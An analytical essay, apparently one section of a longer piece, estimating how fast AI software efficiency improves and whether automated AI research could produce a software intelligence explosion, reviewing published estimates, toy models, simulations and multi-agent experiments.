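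They also suggest why history might be a poor guide. Because their training runs were growing, developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale and had little reason to look for others. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for methods that get more from small runs, and might find them.

Scale dependence affects the number of workers mainly through the trade described earlier, in which a company uses a training gain to make its model smaller. If training gains stop on fixed hardware, that trade stops freeing more compute. Rounding parameters and managing memory better can still raise A without a larger training run.

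### Catching up, data and teachers

MIRI's estimate is high partly because it measures how little compute developers need to reach an ability that some model already has. Later developers know that the goal is possible and roughly how others reached it, and they may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Building a model that surpasses all existing ones is harder, and these figures don't imply that the best possible model improves as if training compute had grown 60-fold.

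Catching up, though, is the kind of progress that matters for counting workers. A company that already has a good AI worker wants an equally good one that takes less compute to run, and it can use the first to train the second. But MIRI counts training compute, which can fall much further than the compute needed to run a model, as it did with DistilBERT.

The MIRI figure also depends on which models are in the data. In replies under the LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, its author discusses the influence of Grok 3, an outlier, and agrees that it is a weakness that many proprietary models lack good compute estimates. He expects the absence of these models to make the estimate too low. Extrapolating from a short period can also produce absurd results. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about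 a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve more than 200 million times in a year (5<sup>12</sup>).

Data explains another part of the disagreement. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and Ho doubts that their designs differ enough to explain that. Developers now filter their training text carefully and generate some of it with other models. Both practices reduce the compute needed for training, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the model that wrote the text. When a small model learns from a large one, the estimate counts only the small model's training and attributes the reduction in compute to algorithmic progress.

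A company that has already trained a large model can ignore the compute used for that training when it distills the model into a cheaper copy. That compute still counts for the field as a whole, and distillation alone can't produce a model better than all earlier ones.

Gundlach thinks how developers use data matters more than its quality. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and might have trained it much more efficiently on a larger dataset of the same quality. He guesses that better data alone has contributed a factor of 2 to 4 since GPT-2. The LessWrong post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more skeptical about algorithms in general. It attributes the transformer and perhaps another factor of ten since 2018 to conventional improvements in learning algorithms.

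### What prices show about running costs

Companies rarely publish how much compute their models use, but they do publish prices. The price of having an AI do a task is roughly

price = compute used × cost of a unit of compute × markup

Only a fall in compute per task frees compute on existing chips. Suppose the price of a task falls sixfold in a year, while the cost of hardware falls 1.3-fold and competition cuts the seller's markup from 100% to 20%. Those two changes together explain a factor of about 2.2, so compute per task fell about 2.8-fold.

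Cheaper hardware can account for a large part of a fall in cost over several years. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), matched GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. This 600-fold fall works out at 2.5-fold a year, close to the estimates above. Gundlach calculates that the cost of an operation on rented chips fell about elevenfold between 2019 and 2024. Removing that hardware gain leaves a factor of about 55, or 1.8-fold a year.

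Prices for running models have fallen even faster. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a more than 280-fold drop in the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU between late 2022 and late 2024, and warns against comparing this drop with measures of training efficiency. Tadepalli cites declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score required. The price per token can fall faster than the price of a completed task if newer models use more tokens per task.

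*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and three co-authors, tries to isolate how much of the fall in AI prices comes from algorithms. It finds that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. To reduce the effect of markups, the authors then look only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so many companies compete to sell the same one. Dividing out hardware progress of about 1.3-fold a year leaves a gain of 3.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

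This is the closest available measurement of growth in A, but it has clear weaknesses. It covers a small number of models between April 2024 and November 2025, and the result depends strongly on the score chosen. Developers can also tune models to do well on a known test, in which case the cheaper model isn't an equivalent worker. None of the estimates here holds constant how well a model does a full job in AI research.

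| Estimate | What falls | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training compute for fixed text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed ability | To 2025 | 6× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Training compute to match an existing ability | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to match GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 2.5× | |
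| Gundlach | Training operations at GPT-2's scale, same data | 2019–2026 | 1.6× | |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Training compute at the frontier | 2012–2023 | 2.2× | |
| The same, without scale-dependent gains | Training compute at any scale | 2012–2023 | 1.09× | |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference compute, inferred from prices | 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |

The rates for training and running in the first and last rows are close to each other and to a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Because the three figures measure different things, their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes how close they are, but rejects both Amodei's rate and the one from *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

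Tadepalli nevertheless needs a single rate for inference efficiency, and combines four to get it. The price-based rate gets half the weight, and three others share the rest equally: the rate in the first row of the table, the rate for gains that don't depend on scale, and a rate for image recognition, where the compute needed halved every nine months. The combined estimate is a 2.5-fold gain each year, with a 95% range of about 1.5 to 7.5. The weights are judgment calls, and three of the four rates measure training efficiency.

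If a company used every such gain to run more copies on the same chips, its 1,000 AI workers would become about 16,000 after three years at the central rate. It would have 3,500 at the low end of the range and 430,000 at the high end. If only the gains that don't depend on scale continued, it would have about 1,300.

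## How more workers could bring the next efficiency gain sooner

The figure of 16,000 AI workers after three years assumes that efficiency gains keep arriving at a steady rate. If the workers all do AI research, the gains could start arriving faster, because 16 times as many workers would be looking for the next one. But researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so each gain may take more work than the last.

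### Papers and doublings

In Forethought's report on the software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare these two effects with a toy model. The hardware never changes. Every AI researcher can do all the tasks in AI research and writes one paper a month, and the number of papers written so far measures progress. Better software reduces the compute each researcher needs but doesn't make anyone more productive, so the model covers runtime efficiency and leaves out capability improvements.

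The company starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers.

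If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three papers and finish in 1.5 months. For the next doubling, four researchers need 4.5 papers and finish in 1.125 months.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers, tripling each time | Months | Papers, rising 1.5-fold | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |
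| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |
| Fifth | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.63 |

The company reaches 32 researchers after 26 months in one case and after six in the other.

Let f be the factor by which the number of papers rises from one doubling to the next. The workforce doubles each time, so each doubling takes f/2 times as long as the one before. If f is exactly 2, every doubling takes two months and the workforce grows exponentially. If f is above 2, progress slows down. If it is below 2, progress speeds up, and the times become so short that even an endless series of them has a finite sum:

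2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

### Returns to research

The usual way to express this is with *r*, the returns to software research: the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Cumulative effort means all the work done so far, which in the toy model is the total number of papers. When each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, that total runs 2, 8, 26, 80 and soon roughly triples with every doubling of efficiency. In general it grows by a factor of f, so doubling the total yields

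r = ln 2 / ln f

doublings of efficiency. For f = 3 this gives an r of 0.63, and for f = 1.5 it gives 1.71. The turning point, f = 2, is r = 1. Solving for f shows that each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the last.

Forethought estimates that with human researchers, efficiency has been doubling about every six months, and guesses that abundant AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings still produce a 32-fold gain in 300 days. Forethought compares this gain, very roughly, with the yearly improvement in today's best AI systems, which also benefit from more and better chips. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the 32-fold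 gain takes 73 days.

So r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it starts. If progress starts fast enough, a year can still bring very large advances even as the feedback loop weakens.

### Why the workforce never becomes infinite

The accelerating version of the toy model has an infinite number of researchers at the end of the eighth month, running on a fixed stock of chips and each using no compute. This happens because the model applies the same factor of 1.5 to every doubling. The twentieth doubling takes about six hours and brings the workforce to a million. The important question is whether the factor would stay at 1.5 for anywhere near that many doublings.

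People have mistakenly assumed that human population growth would keep accelerating. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses this growth as an example of an accelerating loop, since more people could farm more land and also invent better ways to farm it. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 60 years to double from 1.6 billion and 40 to double again. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a famous 1960 model that extrapolated this pattern to an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations instead expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

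Software has limits too. No algorithm will let a pocket calculator do the work of a top expert. Once software is as good as it can be on the available chips, further research can't improve it and r is 0. If r starts above 1, it has to pass through 1 on the way down, so progress begins to slow while there are still many improvements left to find. Davidson and colleagues describe acceleration as only ever one part of an S-curve.

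If r is above 1 today, progress should therefore accelerate for a period whose length depends on how quickly r falls. Forethought adds that if AI can do all of AI research sooner, people will have used up less of the easy progress by then, so r is more likely to be above 1 when the loop begins.

### Measuring r in other software

Nobody can observe a fully automated research loop yet, but researchers can measure how much software has improved as human effort has grown. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, do this with a standard equation from growth economics:

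growth rate of A = θ · I<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

Here A is the efficiency of the software and I is the research effort going into it. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment, β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and θ is a constant. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, I grows in proportion to A, because twice the efficiency means twice as many researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A<sup>λ − β</sup>, so it rises over time if λ > β, which is the same condition as r > 1. The toy model is the special case in which λ is 1, because two researchers write exactly twice as many papers as one.

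When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Productivity in the US economy grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. Estimates for software are much higher.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range | What researchers made more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
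| Computer chess | 0.83 | (standard error 0.15) | Running the program |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | Use of training data |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | Running the program |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | Running the program |

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error, and the estimate is of how much practice the AI needs to learn a task. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, within given limits.

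The chess estimate has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test every proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program. Erdil and colleagues convert those gains into compute savings, and they measure effort by the number of tests rather than the number of people. They get an r of 0.83, about one standard error below 1. In the toy model, that value makes each doubling take 15% longer than the last.

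For the other four fields, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years and the number of people publishing relevant papers. In effect, each estimate rests on a single data point, which is why the ranges are so wide. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work, gives the most weight to chess and concludes that the results are not strong evidence that software progress could accelerate by itself.

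Three of the five estimates measure runtime efficiency, which the loop depends on, but none of those three is for language models. The vision estimate, which later work relies on most, measures training efficiency. By the conversion given earlier, each doubling of training efficiency corresponds to between half a doubling and one doubling of runtime efficiency, so an r of 1.4 for training implies an r between 0.7 and 1.4 for runtime. That range is too wide to show whether the loop accelerates. Forethought mentions a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI that suggests r is at least as high for language models as for vision.

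### From 1.4 to 1.2

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from the vision estimate and adjust it for what it leaves out. They also count capability improvements. If a software change speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
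| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, add to this | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy gains at new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in both directions nearly cancel out, and each adjustment is a judgment call. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, for example, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition, one with a doubling time of 9 months and the other with 16. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance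 of acceleration at about 60%. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put it at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human decisions that might slow progress.

In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden estimate r for the case where software research reduces the compute needed to run AI without making it more capable, as in the toy model. Converting from training compute to running compute lowers their initial value of 1.4 to about 1. Accounting for methods such as distillation, rounding parameters, reusing stored results and sending easy tasks to smaller models then raises it to between 1 and 2. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1.

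That conclusion looks too optimistic, because the appendix doesn't apply the last three reductions in the table, which together cut the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. Cutting the range of 1 to 2 by the same proportion gives roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Some of the reductions may matter less here, since engineers can find better ways to round parameters without larger and larger experiments. Still, a loop that only multiplies copies of the same AI would probably fade. The case for acceleration depends on research that also makes each copy better at research.

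### Simulating the loop

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens once AI can do all of AI research while the company's compute stays fixed. They run the simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
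| Doublings in the pace of research when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up comes from replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much thinking, but the median estimate is that progress becomes only eight times faster, because the AIs share the same compute for experiments and partly duplicate each other's work. The evidence for this estimate is thin. One source is a survey of five AI researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. Most of the estimation methods gave a speed-up in software progress of between 10 and 28. The median was set lower partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier discoveries.

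Estimating the distance to the limits takes even more guesswork. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to do all of AI research takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations, and they estimate that a human brain performs 10<sup>24</sup> while growing up. That suggests training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matches human learning. They then multiply this by another 10,000 to 10 billion for improvements on the brain, which learns from little data and spends much of its time on things other than AI research. They acknowledge that such gains would far exceed any on record. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches 0 at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings.

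The last input makes both acceleration and slowdown gentler than in the toy model, where doubling the number of researchers always doubles the pace. At the median of 0.3, if r is 3, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, instead of 63%. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 9% longer than the one before, instead of 35% longer.

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress happens within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth does. Three years of progress means roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so if compute stays fixed, three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress at the recent rate.

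Much of this result comes from the initial speed-up, not from the loop. If software progress stayed at its initial pace for the whole year, there would be a 60% chance of three years of progress and a 17% chance of ten. The simulation's unrounded figures are close to these, at 57% and 18%, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade nearly cancel out over a year.

The loop makes a much bigger difference over shorter periods. In the simulation, the chance of making three years' progress within four months is 41%, and the chance of making ten years' progress in that time is 12%. If progress stayed at its initial pace, those chances would be 21% and zero. So if the assumptions are right, a very fast year is likely with or without acceleration, but the chance of a burst lasting a few months depends heavily on r.

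A variant of the simulation starts with today's AI and lets its contribution to research grow gradually. It uses a median r of 1.7 and places the limits further away, because software has not yet improved as much. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted".

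### Will the returns last?

Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth it requires. They predict that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it surpasses humans by as much as humans surpass mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

Thorstad's paper came out before Forethought's and mainly answers the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Chalmers had argued that a more intelligent designer always builds a proportionately more intelligent system, and pointed to how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person would have. Thorstad replies that one example from the early days of computing can't show that the pattern will hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

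Estimates of r are better evidence than the example of Turing, but the same objection applies to them. The vision estimate covers about a decade of research by people whose compute kept growing. The simulation depends on an assumption about how r will change while software improves by a factor of a million or more. Davidson and Houlden say that their assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction".

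Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find is less of a problem for the loop, because r already includes this effect. Even in the accelerating version of the toy model, every doubling requires more papers than the last. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. One of his main examples is chip research, where progress per unit of research effort fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Yet by Davidson's estimate, which Forethought says may be somewhat high, the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research. So r can stay far above 1 even as ideas for better chips become much harder to find.

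Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and the prediction of protein structures. This doesn't affect how many workers the same chips can run, because halving the compute each worker needs doubles the number of workers, however we measure intelligence. But it casts doubt on the step that raises r from 1.4 to 2.8, which assumes that a more efficiently trained model is much better at research. Since efficiency alone probably isn't enough for acceleration, this is his most damaging objection to Davidson and Houlden's estimate.

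Thorstad's argument is weaker against more modest predictions. Three years of progress in one year would be a dramatic change, but it requires a gap far smaller than the one between humans and mice. He grants that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

### Headcount as a measure of effort

Most estimates of r measure effort by the number of researchers or authors, so the result depends on which people are included. Suppose a field's software doubles in efficiency every year. If we count only the people working on the leading programs, and their number also doubles every year, r is 1. If we count everyone in the field, and that number doubles only every two years, r is 2. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a new field the narrower count can grow far faster because it starts from a lower base.

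Headcounts also leave out other causes of progress. If AI researchers found better algorithms partly because they had more compute for experiments each year, an estimate based on headcount attributes some of the compute's effect to the researchers, and so overstates how much AI researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. Changes in the average quality of researchers can distort the estimate in either direction.

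In the US productivity data, for example, research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of figures are worth only about three data points for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out statistically that λ is zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

If we assume that research has some effect, as nearly everyone does, the data give a fairly precise r of about 0.25. This estimate therefore assumes the link between more researchers and faster progress, which the loop depends on. It seems safe to assume that more researchers help somewhat, but much less safe to assume that the relationship measured for a growing human workforce will hold for a workforce that suddenly becomes hundreds of times larger.

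The Effective Altruism Forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* instead measures effort inside AI companies, where staff and compute are easier to define. According to an automatically generated summary posted under it, the estimate gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in research, which cuts the returns to labour alone about threefold and puts them below 1. The post also proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to test directly how much their progress depends on compute.

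### Waiting for the next model to train

In the toy model, efficiency doubles as soon as the researchers finish the last paper. But many improvements don't free up any compute until a company has trained a new model, and training a leading model can take months.

Suppose every doubling in the accelerating case requires a two-month training run after the papers are finished. The first three doublings then take 4, 3.5 and 3.1 months, and later ones approach two months but never take less, however good the returns to research are. Ten doublings take more than 27 months instead of about 7.5. This is a pessimistic case, since researchers can keep working while a model trains, and one run can include several improvements.

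Training runs can also become shorter. Forethought gives the example of a company with two-month runs that improves its training efficiency 30-fold. The company could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. If each run in the toy model takes 75% as long as the last, training adds a total of eight months, so the total time converges to 16 months instead of 8. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

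The drawback of this solution is that any efficiency gain a company uses to shorten training runs can't also go into better models. Davidson and Houlden account for this in another variant of their simulation, in which the length of a training run has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. By their rough estimate, the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, and shortening the runs takes a sixth doubling. This barely changes the results. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one is 57%, compared with 56% without the drawback, and the chance for ten years is 19%, compared with 17%. One reason is that the effect also works in reverse, so a company whose progress is slowing can use longer runs and get better models from them.

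Improvements to an existing model, such as rounding its parameters to fewer bits, avoid the wait. But a company that has already gone from 16 bits per parameter to 4 can't do so again. For the loop to continue for ten or twenty doublings, most of them will probably have to come from newly trained models.

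## Why twice as many AI workers may not do twice the research

In the toy model, two researchers always write twice as many papers as one. Real researchers sometimes spend months on an idea that someone else is already testing, and if one AI worker can't solve a problem, a thousand copies of it may not solve it either. Both can happen even if the workers have all the compute they need for experiments.

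### Duplicated work

Economists represent duplication with λ, the exponent on research effort in the growth equation above. Multiplying the number of workers by m multiplies the pace of research by m<sup>λ</sup>. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of workers multiplies the pace by 2<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 1.41. An efficiency gain that 1,000 AI workers would find in 30 days would then take 2,000 workers about 21 days, and finding it in 15 days would take 4,000.

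Duplication makes extra researchers less useful, but they can still be worth the money. Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, include duplication in a model of research spending and find that the economy still typically spends too little on research.

Since r equals λ/β, an estimate of r from past progress already includes the effect of duplicated work. For a given r, a lower λ only makes the acceleration or slowdown more gradual, as in the simulation above.

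Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* but say they know of no good evidence about its value. They apply λ to the number of copies but not to their speed, because a worker who thinks faster doesn't duplicate its own work. Thirty times as many copies therefore provide only 30<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 7.7 times as much useful effort, while making each copy 30 times as fast provides 30 times as much. After allowing for the shared supply of experiments, they estimate that the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast.

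### What happens in teams of AI agents

Copies of one model have the same training and tend to have the same ideas. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four AI agents worked on libexpat, a program for reading XML files, and shared their attempts and notes. Within 13 minutes, two of the agents had each built the same two features, and the second version of each feature added nothing to the best score. Both agents started on the first feature before either could see the other's attempt. They duplicated the second even though one agent had announced its plan, because the other would have learned of it only by re-reading the right note.

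The statistics of surveys offer a way to measure this kind of overlap. If the answers of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents provide as much information as

N<sub>eff</sub> = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, ten agents count as 5.3, a hundred count as 9.2, and no team counts as more than ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows ρ to change with the size of the team, in proportion to N<sup>−b</sup>. For b between 0 and 1, the effective size of a large team then grows roughly as N<sup>b</sup>, which is the same pattern as λ. This measure counts all agreement as redundancy, including when agents agree because they have all found the right answer, and it says little about whether a team can discover anything new.

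More agents can make results worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises at first as copies of a model join a team, then falls as they repeat and contradict one another. On abstract algebra and formal logic, accuracy fell by 27% as teams using Llama-3.1-70B grew from one agent to eight. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the team quadrupled the compute it needed.

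Better organization can recover some of the loss. *AutoScientists* (2026) compares a coordinated team of agents to six agents that shared nothing, all trying to improve a small language model's text prediction. The team reduced the error measure from 0.998 to 0.9777, while the best of the isolated agents reached 0.9833. But the team ran 71 experiments and the isolated agents only 50, so some of the difference may come from the extra attempts. The isolated agents also ended up with incompatible versions of the program, which makes their discoveries hard to combine.

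Companies can also make the agents less alike. According to *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), a team's outputs overlap more as the team grows, but less when its members differ. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), research agents stopped making progress partly because they became more cautious as their sessions went on. Agents that periodically forgot their history while communicating as a team did 10% better on average than strong baselines that ran agents in parallel.

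So λ can change, and a company with thousands of AI workers would have good reason to raise it. These experiments used small teams on narrow tasks, and none measured λ for an entire research workforce.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

In the standard equation, with any λ above 0, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress. Tadepalli considers this implausible for AI research. He points out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

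Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, while AI can do only a share α, his measure of *capability*. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. The stock of chips and the number of human researchers, L, stay fixed. Multiplying efficiency by the stock of chips gives X, the supply of AI labour measured in human researchers. The company assigns its people and chips to tasks to maximise research output.

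The tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, so even a lot of work on one can't fully make up for neglecting another. The table is based on Tadepalli's formula, with his central value of 0.61 for σ and a company of 1,000 human researchers. It shows the company's research output as a multiple of what its people would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 1,000 AI workers | 10,000 AI workers | 100,000 AI workers | Unlimited AI workers |
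|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 68 | 370 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 134,000 |

If AI can do half the tasks, going from 1,000 AI workers to 2,000 raises research by 36%, and going to 100,000 doesn't even triple it. The AI workers finish their half quickly, and progress then depends on how fast 1,000 people can do the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect. However many AI workers the company has, its research can't exceed

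L / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

Making AI more capable raises this ceiling but doesn't add workers. If the company has 1,000 human and 1,000 AI workers, it gains nothing when the share of tasks AI can do rises from 50% to 99%, because it has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. The 2,000 workers still do at most 2,000 workers' worth of research.

The ceilings depend heavily on σ. If tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all, σ would be 0 and the ceilings would be 2, 10 and 100 instead of 5.9, 370 and 134,000. Tadepalli acknowledges that nobody has estimated σ for AI and human researchers. He takes his value of 0.61 from a model of how AI automates the wider economy.

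### Two conditions for an explosion

A software intelligence explosion in this model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when AI technology improves by 1%, and let μ be the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. As before, β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The conditions are

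efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

In words, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double both efficiency and the ceiling that human-only tasks impose. Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives the *efficiency returns*, r<sub>E</sub>, and the *capability returns*, r<sub>C</sub>. Both have to exceed 1. The lower of the two determines whether progress eventually speeds up or slows down, so a very high value of one can't compensate for a low value of the other.

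The efficiency returns are the familiar r, applied to the compute needed to run AI. Tadepalli estimates them by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. For efficiency he uses his combined rate of 2.5-fold a year, and for effort he uses the growth in staff at leading AI companies since late 2022, about 2.4-fold a year. Expressed as continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so

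r<sub>E</sub> = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of research effort then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the condition requires.

The efficiency returns depend heavily on which staff are counted. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would raise the returns to more than 4. Counting compute for experiments as part of research effort would lower them to 0.8. The periods also don't match, since the main efficiency estimate starts only in 2024.

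Capability is harder to measure, because there is no public list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. If we know how working time is distributed across short and long tasks, we can use growth in the horizon to calculate how fast the human-only share is shrinking.

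The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Larger training runs caused some of that growth and would stop on fixed hardware, so he counts only the 46% that he attributes to software. He also estimates that the human-only share shrinks 1.31% for each 1% rise in the horizon. That gives

r<sub>C</sub> = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86)

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs.

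Tadepalli then draws all the inputs at random from ranges that reflect the published evidence, 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability is well below the central estimate because in most draws σ is below 0.61 and long tasks make up a larger share of research.

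Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, and these lead to an explosion. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, and in 7% efficiency does but capability doesn't. Neither condition holds in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency has the lower return of the two in 80% of draws.

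The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate disagree widely. When the draws are ranked by efficiency progress, none of the slowest fifth leads to an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth do. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove 24%.

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers. It leaves out training compute and experimental compute, so his results can't show whether a shortage of either would stop an explosion. He also counts better work on a task that AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, so an AI that chose research directions better than any human would count as a large supply of ordinary labour on that task. This is a smaller-scale version of the assumption behind the Radford example, that enough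 quantity can replace quality.

The model also assumes that some tasks will always require humans, although their share shrinks. If AI could do all of AI research, the human ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, as in the toy model.

### How much research consists of long tasks

The figure of 1.31 comes from assuming that task lengths have a *Pareto tail*, meaning that beyond a certain length, the share of working time spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T<sup>−k</sup>, with k = 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% (1 − 2<sup>−k</sup>) of the remaining human-only work. If people still have to do 20% of the work, one doubling reduces that to 8% and the next to about 3%.

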